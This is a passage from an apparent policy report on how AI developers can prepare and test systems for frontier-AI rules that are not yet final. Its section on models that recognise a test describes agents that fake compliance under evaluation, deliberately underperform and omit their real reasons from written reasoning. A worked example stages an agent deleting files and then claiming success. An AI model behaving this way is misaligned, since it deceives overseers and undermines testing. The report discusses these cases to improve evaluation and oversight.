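The evidence strongly supports the first half of the pattern. CSIS compared nine texts, including voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and some publication. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that began writing a safety framework in 2024 could have used it almost everywhere.

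But these nine texts are not independent confirmations. CSIS found that many of the same experts, companies and campaign groups had worked on several of them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and the California report. Utilities' carbon price forecasts were close to one another for a similar reason, and they were wrong. AI lawmakers, however, were copying texts they had the power to enact, so the agreement among the texts helped bring about the outcome.

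Much of the convergence also came from legislators removing the parts of New York's law that differed from California's, and most of those parts were demanding. The content therefore settled partly by becoming less strict, so it is slightly misleading to say that content settled while strictness changed.

Some rules became stricter, though. SB 53 first defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, but the final text lowered this to 50, and New York and Illinois adopted the same threshold. Illinois also added its audits. Fines rose too, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's maximum.

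The laws differ most on points that would change a test plan. A company preparing for the EU has to assess whether its model can manipulate people on a large scale, a danger not listed in any US state law in the table. Under the state laws, a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident. The June draft omits that case but would include some near misses.

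Before September 2025, the best available draft of California's law was a poor guide to what the state would enact. Once SB 53 passed, its text predicted the next two states' laws well, except for New York's 72-hour deadline and the Illinois audits. A developer deciding when to build would have learned the most from SB 53's final text, and waiting for it would have had little disadvantage, since it came three months before that law took effect and more than a year before the other two did.

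### What is in prospect in December 2026

The RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. With less than a month to go, a developer can treat that date as close to certain. It is less clear whether the laws will still apply in their present form at the end of 2027, because the administration wants to remove state laws like these. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

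Congress could settle the matter by passing its own law. In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed its preemption of state law and sharpened the auditing rules, according to Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

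The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Both chambers are very unlikely to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, when it would lapse. The sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after winning them in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. A bill would still need the signature of a president who has opposed most AI regulation, or enough votes to override a veto. Because the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and overlaps heavily with laws already in force, it should have much better odds of becoming law than the average bill, but hardly better than even odds for 2027.

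If it did pass, developers would lose less of their preparation than the word "preemption" suggests, because they would still need a framework, a way to report incidents and a record of their risk assessments. A company that had trained staff to meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline could take longer if Congress kept the 15 days in the June draft. A company that had not arranged for auditors, because California and New York do not require them, would have more to do.

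The EU's rules for hiring software and other high-risk uses are due to apply on 2 December 2027. The EU has postponed them once, and some of the causes remain. For example, companies need guidance on how to monitor their systems after sale, but the Commission does not have to publish it until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. If that is right, companies will have the same reasons to ask for another delay.

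A second postponement would need another law. The last one took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which was unusually fast. Even at that speed, the Commission would have to propose a new delay by late March 2027 for it to take effect in time. If it has proposed nothing by the end of spring, developers can be considerably more confident in the December date.

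## How can an AI system be tested against a rule that has no final text?

A developer can be fairly sure a rule is coming and still have no wording to test against. Even final wording may not specify how to measure what it requires, as was true of much of the EU's AI Act in 2024. Researchers have tried to test AI systems in both situations, and bank supervisors have had to solve a similar problem with climate policy.

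### Grading companies against a draft

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, which included duties for companies that build foundation models, the large models that other firms build products on. The next day Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford published grades for ten of those companies in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023). They counted 22 requirements in the draft and chose the 12 that an outsider could check from public information. They wrote their own scale from 0 to 4 for each one, because the draft did not define compliance precisely. Two researchers independently scored every company, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

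Tech Brew (2023) reported that BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face, scored 36 out of a possible 48 points, while Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21. Three companies, including Anthropic, scored less than a quarter of the possible points. Many companies did badly on the same four subjects: copyrighted training data, energy use, how they reduced risks, and how they tested their models.

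The grades also gave some idea of whether companies could comply. Adding up the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42, so at least one of them was already doing most of what the draft required. It is less clear that a single company could do it all. Developers that released their models openly scored well on disclosing data and computing power, but found it harder to monitor how people used the models. The 12 graded requirements also excluded some of the draft's most demanding ones, so the scores understated the work involved.

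*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024), published the day the Act entered into force, describes how the final text differed from the draft. Parliament's draft treated all providers alike, but the Act has two main tiers, with most of the demanding duties in the upper one. Developers of general-purpose models must publish only a summary of their training data, which no longer has to deal specifically with copyright. They give the rest of the required information to regulators or to firms that build on their models. The maximum fine rose from 2% of worldwide turnover to 3%.

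A company that had used the 2023 grades as a to-do list would have collected mostly the right information but been wrong about who would receive it. The grades themselves matched the final Act less well. A company lost points in 2023 for publishing nothing about its tests, although the final Act would let it send the results to officials privately. Public evidence cannot show whether the company had any results to send. The upper tier would also have excluded most of the four models named above. Only GPT-4 was among the eight models that Bommasani and colleagues listed in August 2024 as meeting the tier's default computing threshold.

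### Turning principles into benchmarks

By October 2024 the Act was law, but the technical standards meant to explain it were not ready. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) wrote their own technical interpretation. They started from the Act's six ethical principles, worked out what each would require of a language model, and matched those requirements to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models and converted each result to a score between 0 and 1.

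Some duties were easy to turn into tests. The Act says that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system, so the researchers asked each model 74 yes-or-no questions, some misleading, and counted how often it denied being human. For fairness, one benchmark checked whether a model's judgements about people's income depended on their sex. The researchers had no test for the first principle, human oversight, because it concerns how people run the whole system rather than how the model answers.

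GPT-4 Turbo had the best overall average, 0.84, and the weakest models scored 0.72. These averages are a poor guide to compliance, because a company cannot make up for failing one duty by doing well on another. All 12 models scored 0 on machine-readable marks for AI-generated text, since none had a built-in watermark. This was a useful early warning, because the Act requires such marks. All 12 scored 1 on protecting personal data, but only because the available tests could not detect memorised data in any of them.

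In other areas, the problem was a missing pass mark or a missing test. Models scored between 0.37 and 0.63 on fairness, but nobody could say which of those scores would be lawful. The Act calls for "appropriate" traceability and explainability, but the researchers found no adequate way to measure a language model's explainability. A developer can collect fairness scores now and apply a pass mark when one exists, but can't yet do the same for explainability.

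### Judging the paperwork

Many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems concern a company's procedures, and assessors check those largely by reading documents. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do that reading. Companies rarely publish such documents, so the researchers had a model write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. The excerpts covered five articles of the Act and eight uses, including exam proctoring and credit scoring. For two thirds of the excerpts, the instructions steered the model towards describing a violation.

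Three legal experts from a team of six rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. One credit-scoring excerpt received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one expert who was habitually harsh and another who was habitually lenient. Without those two, agreement rises to 0.786.

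Ten language models, all from 2025 or earlier, then rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the excerpts. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient, but its ratings were less accurate on the researchers' other measures.

Newer models may well match the legal experts more closely, but even a model that agreed with them perfectly would be wrong wherever a judge later disagreed. When the experts did their work in 2025, no court had interpreted the Act, and the technical standards were still missing.

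In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose automating compliance entirely. They argue that AI systems change so quickly that a human assessor's report may be out of date by the time it is finished. One program, the "Inspector", would check a system against the law. Another, the "Mechanic", would repair any faults and rerun the Inspector until it found none. The Inspector would need complete, current and verifiable information. A mistaken pass would be especially harmful, because the Mechanic would then leave a real fault in place.

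The Inspector is attractive when a rule is unfinished because a developer could edit its criteria whenever the draft changed and repeat every check overnight. The repair loop is riskier because a program that keeps altering a model until it passes may find changes that satisfy the criteria without making the model any safer, and the criteria are partly guesswork when the law has no final text. Developers would do better to automate the checks and leave the repairs to people, at least until the text is settled.

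### Tests for changing moral standards

Moral standards never get a final text, so a test for them has to use something else. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used history, collecting 38 gigabytes of writing from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. They trained two language models on each century's texts to stand in for the people of the time. They then asked these 18 models roughly 5,100 questions about morals and worldviews and summarised each model's answers in 19 numbers.

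The AI system under test moves forward one century at a time and learns from the preferences of that century's stand-in. One test scores how closely the system matches the values of the century it has reached. Another gives more credit for matching the values of later centuries. In a third, the system also influences the stand-in, so the researchers can see whether the system's influence slows moral change.

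Qiu and colleagues compared systems that followed each century's values with systems that projected past changes into the future. Neither approach was consistently better. With one common training method, the best projecting system scored 29.5 on predicting later values and the best follower scored 23.3. With another method, the best follower was slightly ahead, 31.7 to 31.3. The simplest kind of projection did not come first in any test.

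The researchers call these results exploratory and say that their stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts are in English. The stand-ins were also adapted from Llama 3, so even the thirteenth-century one had been trained on modern writing, which may have made later values easier to predict. More fundamentally, the method tests how well a system predicts what people came to believe, so a system would score well for correctly predicting a change for the worse. A developer would still have to decide whether the predicted opinion was sound.

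### Stress tests for policies nobody has adopted

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a specified set of bad events. For climate policy, many supervisors take these events from the scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) explains how the NGFS's modellers build the scenarios.

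They begin with seven policy scenarios, which differ mainly in how far governments go beyond what they have already done. "Current Policies" includes only measures already in place. Another scenario adds governments' pledges for 2030. In "Net Zero 2050", countries meet their long-term targets and global net emissions fall to zero by 2050. In "Delayed Transition", governments do nothing new until 2030 and then act abruptly.

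The modellers turn each story into limits, for example on total emissions, and use three separate models of energy, land and the economy to calculate how the world might stay within them. They adjust the carbon price until the model meets the target. The result is a shadow price, like those that utilities used in their plans. It represents the cost of cutting the last tonne and is not a prediction of any tax. A fourth model converts the results into effects on growth, inflation and interest rates. For the Delayed Transition, it also includes a loss of business confidence in 2031 and 2032.

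The European Central Bank (ECB) based the scenarios for its 2022 climate stress test on earlier ones from the NGFS. According to Elderson (2022), in *Climate Risk Stress Test 2022*, one scenario brought forward a rise in the carbon price and compressed it into three years, while others ran for 30. The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) puts the combined losses of 41 banks at about €70 billion from that sudden rise, a flood, and a year of drought and heat. The ECB warns that this figure significantly understates the risk, because the scenarios included no recession, the data were crude, and the test covered only about a third of the banks' exposures. Over 30 years, the banks projected lower losses if governments phased in policies gradually than if they delayed and then rushed them in.

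The exercise revealed more about the banks' methods than about their losses. About 60% of the banks had no well-integrated way of testing for climate risk. Different banks reported different emissions for the same corporate customer, and many banks' credit models barely reacted to the shocks. The ECB did not use the results to set capital requirements, so banks could reveal these weaknesses without immediately having to raise money. Similarly, when an AI developer first tests a system against an expected rule, discovering that nobody kept the right logs could be more useful than the score.

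The NGFS (2024) says its scenarios are neither the most probable nor the most desirable futures. It assigns them no probabilities because, according to its *General questions*, doing so could give "a false sense of certainty". Each scenario supports a conditional statement, such as that a bank would lose a certain amount if governments delayed and then acted abruptly. That statement can be true and useful even if governments never act that way. A dated forecast, such as Synapse's prediction of a federal carbon price, can turn out wrong.

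But a bank or a developer cannot use scenarios alone to decide how much to spend on preparing for a policy, because that also depends on how likely the policy is. A developer can cheaply test a system against an unlikely rule to see what would happen, and needs an estimate of the rule's probability only when it considers changing the product.

The NGFS has also had to revise its own estimates, raising its range for global economic losses in 2050 from 2–5% to 7–15% after a new study of the damage done by warming (NGFS, 2024). It now warns users that *Nature* has published a retraction of the study, and lists which outputs depended on it. Banks that had used only the policy results had nothing to redo, but a bank could not have removed the faulty part from a combined loss figure if it had not kept the steps behind it.

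### A procedure for unfinished rules

These attempts suggest a procedure that a developer could follow before a rule's text is final.

1. List the plausible rules and sort them by stage: enacted, formally proposed, predicted, or only argued for. Count near-copies of the same text as one rule.
2. Write down what each rule would require, of whom, and from when. If there is no text, write a lenient, a middling and a strict version.
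3. Turn each requirement into something that staff can measure. Mark the ones that nobody can measure yet.
4. Find the measurements that most of the scenarios need, and make those first. Keep a cheap test for any rule that is unlikely but drastic, such as a ban.
5. Store the evidence itself as well as the verdict. That means the version of the model, the instructions and tools it had, full transcripts, times and costs.
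6. Set dates for scoring the evidence again, and list events that would bring a date forward.

The first two steps resemble a British or Norwegian weapons review that considers future law, but a developer can also write down what would change its mind. The fourth step follows the example of PacifiCorp, a utility that committed to the resources its planning model selected at every carbon price.

Writing several versions of a rule also helps with vague terms. If a system passes even the strict version of "appropriate", or fails even the lenient one, the developer doesn't need to know what a court will decide. The developer has to guess only when a system passes the lenient version but fails the strict one. However, a strict version that no legislator has suggested is of little use, because any system will fail a test that is strict enough.

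Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an AI agent trained to satisfy the letter of a law may find a loophole, while one trained to follow its spirit needs the kind of moral and social judgement that laws were supposed to make unnecessary. An unfinished rule has no settled wording, so a developer has to start with its purpose and ask what harm the sponsors want to prevent, though people will disagree about that too.

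Before a technical standard exists, a developer can compare one version of its system with the next. Once the standard is published, the developer can apply its pass mark to the stored results if the standard requires a similar test. If it requires a different test, the developer can run that test on the old model, which is a good reason to keep the old model.

### A worked example: an agent model

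Suppose a developer plans to release an agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, in early 2027. The developer considers three scenarios: the state laws could stay in force, a federal law could replace them on the terms of the June 2026 draft, or Congress could add a ban on models that can automate AI research. All the test results below are invented.

| Requirement | State laws stay | Federal law replaces them | Congress adds a ban |
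|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours in New York | Within 15 days | As in whichever law applies |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2028 in Illinois | Every six months | As in whichever law applies |
| Limit on capability | None | None | Yes, wording unknown |

The developer needs incident reports and audits in every scenario, so it starts with those.

**Incident reports.** The developer can test almost all of this requirement now by staging an incident. In a copy of a customer's system, staff arrange for the agent to delete files it was supposed to keep and then claim that all went well. The monitoring software raises an alert after 20 hours, staff confirm the problem after 45, and the report is ready after 80. The report takes 35 hours if the 72-hour clock starts when staff confirm the incident and 60 if it starts at the alert, but it is eight hours late if the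 clock starts at the deletion. All three times are well within a 15-day limit.

Because the developer recorded each time separately, it can rescore the exercise under any of these rules without repeating it. It also knows that saving eight hours would bring it within the limit under the strictest reading. It cannot yet test for how New York's new office will treat borderline incidents or for any further rules the office may make.

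**Outside audit.** The developer can rehearse the audit but cannot find out whether it would pass. It asks an outside team to check the 40 factual claims in its safety framework. The auditors confirm 28, find no records to support seven, and lack the access to check the other five. The developer can fix those 12 gaps long before the first Illinois audit. It might also give the same files to a second team, since the legal experts in the *AIReg-Bench* study often disagreed. If the two teams reach different conclusions about a claim, its wording is probably too loose.

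The official standard of proof, and any decision about which auditors count as independent, must wait until the rule is final. A company that passes a rehearsal with friendly auditors could still fail an audit by stricter ones, but the access arrangements and records would be useful to either team.

**Capability limit.** The developer can measure the capability but cannot tell whether its model would be legal. It gives researchers 20 similar AI research projects and assigns the agent to half of them at random. The projects take an average of ten days without the agent and four days with it, making the work 2.5 times as fast. A ban with a threshold of twice the speed would cover this model, but one with a threshold of five times would not. The Sanders–Casar bill refers to systems that "greatly accelerate" research, which does not settle whether this model would be covered.

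The developer should also record how many projects the agent can finish alone, because a ban might depend on automation rather than speed. Both results are minimums, since the same model may do more after release if someone gives it better tools or more time.

In this example, the first review date is 1 January 2027, when New York's law takes effect. The developer would review the federal scenario when the new Congress publishes its bills, and the audit rehearsal once Illinois explains what auditors must check. A new version of the agent or a major change to its tools should also prompt a review, regardless of legislation, because the old evidence came from a different system.

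### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Hernandez Delgado uses the term "performative compliance" for AI agents that have learned to appear lawful under evaluation and may act otherwise when oversight weakens. The concern rests partly on experiments that Greenblatt and colleagues published in 2024, in which capable models recognised an evaluation and adjusted their behaviour to pass it. Some models also left the real reasons for their actions out of their written reasoning, so reading it is not a complete safeguard.

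In the worked example, this matters most for the capability limit. An agent that deliberately underperformed would appear to fall below the limit, so a low result is weaker evidence than a high one. The problem affects the incident exercise less, because that exercise mainly times the staff and the monitoring software. But staff chose an obvious kind of misconduct, deleting files, and a quick response to it does not show that the software would notice an agent trying to hide its actions. Auditors face the same problem if they see only test results, so they also need records of ordinary use.

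Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work and keep some of them secret from the people who train the model. They can also give an agent the same task twice, once labelled as a test and once presented as a real job. If the agent behaves better when it sees the label, its other test results are too favourable. If it behaves the same way both times, it may be reliable, or it may have recognised both as tests.

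Hernandez Delgado recommends combining a benchmark for lawful behaviour with monitoring after release and limits on what an agent can do. Monitoring provides evidence that tests cannot, but only once customers are using the system. The developer in the example should therefore also review the agent a few weeks after launch and compare its behaviour in use with its behaviour in the tests, even if no law has changed.

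## How do expected rules change which systems get built?

A developer that tests a system against an expected rule may then drop the project, redesign the product to stay under a limit, or sell it in fewer countries. Researchers have studied these responses mostly among companies that buy AI or face rules already in force, so there is less evidence about AI developers preparing for rules that are not yet in force.

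### Projects dropped or postponed

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested whether managers plan to use less AI after reading about its regulation. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, an earlier version by the same four researchers, describe the design. They surveyed 1,245 US managers in August 2019, all at businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, transport or retail, and assigned each to one of five groups at random. Everyone read that early adopters were profiting from AI. The control group then read that managers should think about bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. Each of the other groups read about one of these:

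- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would have made firms disclose how their AI systems worked and affected people
- the federal agency that regulates their industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration
- existing law on negligence and discrimination
- California's new privacy law, due to take effect in January 2020

The managers then said how many of their business processes would use AI in the following year. The average answer was 3.4. Reading about the bill lowered it by 0.55, or about 16%, while reading about an agency had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Reminding managers of existing law lowered the number at least as much as telling them about the bill, so part of the effect may come from thinking about lawsuits rather than expecting a new rule.

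The managers did not plan to spend significantly less on AI overall. Those who read about the bill moved about three percentage points of their AI budget into planning, and managers who read about regulation generally planned to spend less on training staff and buying software. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary, reports that all four texts also led managers to rate safety as more important.

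The experiment recorded managers' intentions within minutes of their reading a paragraph about the bill. The paragraph said the bill would take effect in 2020, although Congress had not passed it and did not pass it that year. The experiment therefore shows how managers react to a rule they believe is imminent, but not how they would react to one with a one-in-three chance of being adopted. Since these managers mostly buy AI, their caution would affect developers only by reducing demand.

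The EU passed the GDPR, its data-protection law, in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied actual products, though mainly after the law had taken effect. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, they estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and cut new releases by 47%.

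The fall in new apps began before the law applied. About 200,000 new apps appeared each quarter until mid-2017, then the number declined as the start date approached and had halved by late 2018. Apple's store showed a similar pattern. A possible reason, based on the paper's model, is that someone deciding whether to develop an app counts the costs over its whole life, including those of a law that starts next year, while the owner of a finished app has already paid to develop it and can keep earning until the law applies.

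A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused much of the exit by removing outdated and low-quality apps in 2018. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day, over a month before the law applied, and Apple's store had no comparable drop in its total. This objection is convincing against the estimate for apps that left, but less so for new apps, which became scarcer in both stores. Some of Apple's decline may be due to its own rules against template-made apps, which it tightened in 2017.

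Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it. The survey missed developers who had already left the business, so the true shares could be higher.

Some of the missing apps would have found users. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, because developers cannot easily tell in advance which apps will succeed. If the success of AI products is equally hard to predict, an expected rule could stop useful ones as well as poor ones. The apps that did appear intruded less on users' privacy, though that trend had started earlier.

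### Policies and jobs before products

A company can write a policy or appoint a compliance manager more cheaply than it can redesign a product. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Many of those studies indicate that companies expecting regulation write internal policies, create specialist jobs and fund review procedures before anyone enforces a rule. Employees also use the prospect of regulation in internal arguments. For example, an engineer may get time to test for bias by telling executives that the company will need the results to sell in a regulated market.

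Some of these changes have reached everyday engineering. In studies from before 2022, staff who tested for unfair treatment of different groups usually did so on their own initiative or after a public complaint. Since 2023, more staff have described regular procedures for this testing, and some teams now look for bias when they first decide what problem a model should solve. In one project, researchers worked with developers and compliance specialists to design an impact-assessment form that matched the EU's AI Act and fitted the developers' existing work.

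It is hard to say how much of the change came from expected rules, because customers were also asking more questions over the same years and AI was attracting far more public attention. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. Few dealt with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The review is good evidence of what staff in other companies say about their work, but weaker evidence about the most capable models.

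Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the committees and documents that regulators expect without changing its decisions. Employers responded similarly when US discrimination law was vague, setting up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of effort even where the treatment of workers had not changed. The reviewed studies describe companies in finance, recruitment and health care that formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone qualified to run them. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that responsible-AI work got less priority than other AI development.

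A new policy is weak evidence that a company is building different systems. An outsider would learn more by asking whether an internal review has ever delayed or changed a release.

### Chips designed to fit under a limit

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is the clearest example of a company designing a product around a numerical limit, in this case one set by US export rules. The rules were already in force, but Nvidia also had to guess where the government would move the limit next.

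In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that met set thresholds for both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100 chip.

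Chinese companies expected the US limit on chip exports to tighten and bought early. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. That October the US government dropped the data-exchange test and extended the restrictions to Nvidia's A800 and H800, before the 2024 orders could be delivered. Unlike truck operators who bought before a new emissions standard, the companies did not know when the new rule would start.

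The first limit had done little to separate dangerous chips from harmless ones. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that was competitive with leading American models.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 on the US government's new measure of processing power, just under the cut-off of 2,400 and far below the H100's score of about 15,800. But the H20 had more and faster memory than the standard H100, which helps when a trained model answers questions. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had warned in December 2023 that if a chip was redesigned around the limit, she would restrict it the next day.

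Her department did not act that fast. The next administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer the government agreed to allow sales again. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, so the H20 lost its main selling point.

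Nvidia could learn more about the next rule from Raimondo's warning than from the 2,400 cut-off, because the warning described what officials wanted to prevent. A chip built to score 2,368 satisfied only one version of the rule. Banks that cut their lending to reach a capital ratio had also met a requirement without doing much to serve its purpose.

### Models and compute thresholds

Compute thresholds give AI developers a similar incentive, which is strongest just above the threshold. A developer planning to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could avoid the EU's stricter tier by using 17% less computation. A developer planning to use 5 × 10^25 would need to use 80% less, and would probably end up with a noticeably weaker model.

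In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that a threshold encourages companies to "optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them less dangerous. They present this as a risk rather than something they have observed. No developer is publicly known to have kept a model below the EU's or California's threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it.

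Epoch AI's estimates show no obvious gap just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If developers were avoiding the threshold, there should be such a gap, and a cluster of models just below it. Epoch lists 33 models released or announced by about mid-2025 that it estimates at 10^25 or more, and six of them fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. One of the six is Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral released in February 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on the threshold. Mistral's next large model exceeded the threshold by more, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25.

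This is only mild evidence against avoidance. The list ends before the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, and Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models were above or below the threshold. When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI estimates computation from the model's test scores, and in trials those estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider could not distinguish a model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 on this list, but by May 2026 it counted the model as above California's threshold of 10^26.

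Regulators may not know much more than outsiders do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing thresholds depend on figures that companies report about themselves.

Staying below the threshold does not guarantee an exemption either. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with only a tenth of the threshold amount of compute, under its power to designate smaller models. Lawmakers could also change what the threshold measures. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime bases a duty on the computation a model uses after training, but the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models listed the shift towards that kind of computation among its reasons for not relying on training compute alone. A developer whose plans depend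 on the present definition could be caught out by a rule change, as Nvidia was with the A800.

### Features withheld from Europe

A company can also keep a product unchanged and not offer it in the region whose rules worry it. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for more information. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch.

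In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming models that handle images as well as text in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, barred companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images, but let them use the text-only ones. Meta's main concern was whether data-protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts.

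All three companies were reacting to laws already in force, so none of the delays is good evidence about the AI Act's later duties. But the companies did not know how regulators would apply those laws to new products. To an engineer choosing a launch date, that uncertainty can feel much like waiting for a rule that has not been written.

The companies' explanations may also be partly tactical. A delay annoys European customers, who may blame their regulators, and it gives a company something to bargain with. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision as an admission that the features would harm competition. Apple eventually launched most of the features, so the law evidently did not make those impossible to sell.

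A company loses little by withholding a feature in Europe, because it can switch the feature on later. Building a separate European model would cost much more, so regional differences are more likely in features and licences than in the underlying models.

### Which design choices are hard to reverse

A developer can change some parts of an AI system while customers are using it. It can update the filter on a model's answers, widen the list of requests the model refuses, or shorten its own deadline for reporting incidents. If a rule is worded differently than expected, the developer can make such changes in days or weeks.

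A developer cannot undo publishing a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and copies remain even if the developer takes down the file. The developer could therefore never comply with a rule that required it to switch off every copy. A developer that keeps the weights private can still publish them later. But expected rules can also favour publishing. The EU's AI Act excuses openly released models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so a smaller developer may have a legal reason to publish.

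Training data is hard to change later because removing what a model has learned from it may require retraining. Developers can instead train the model to avoid a subject, but someone with the weights can often undo that. Records of where the data came from are much easier to keep at the time than to reconstruct later.

**Readable reasoning** depends on how the developer designs and trains the model. Many models work through a problem in words, which people or monitoring software can read. In December 2024, researchers at Meta described a model that did part of this work in internal numbers instead. If a later rule required readable reasoning, the developer of a model like this would probably have to train another one. No government has enacted such a rule, though evaluators may need to see this reasoning under the EU's Code of Practice.

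A developer can start logging what a system does at any time, but it cannot recover logs for the months it did not record. Data-protection law may also limit how long it can keep logs, so storing everything forever is not a safe option.

These differences determine how much a forecast is worth. Suppose acting early costs *E*, changing the system later costs *L*, and early work would fit the final rule. As in the earlier worked example, acting early is cheaper on average if the chance of the rule is above *E*/*L*. If the chance is exactly *E*/*L*, acting early and waiting both cost *E* on average. A perfect forecast would then save an average of *E* × (1 − *E*/*L*), because the developer would spend *E* only when the rule was coming. No forecast could be worth more than that. The table uses invented costs in millions of dollars.

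| Choice | Cost now | Cost later | Acting early pays above | Most a forecast could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter to the model's answers | 2 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Keep records of training data | 2 | 40 | 5% | 1.9 |
| Leave out useful but legally contested data | 20 | 40 | 50% | 10 |

The developer hardly needs a forecast to decide about the filter, because it loses very little by waiting. Keeping records costs little, so the developer needs to know only that the rule is more than 5% likely. The forecast matters more for the contested data, because both choices are expensive. If the rule is 30% likely, using the data costs 12 on average and leaving it out costs 20. At 70%, using it costs 28 on average, so leaving it out is better. Publishing weights is a similar decision, except that the developer can't get the copies back at any price.

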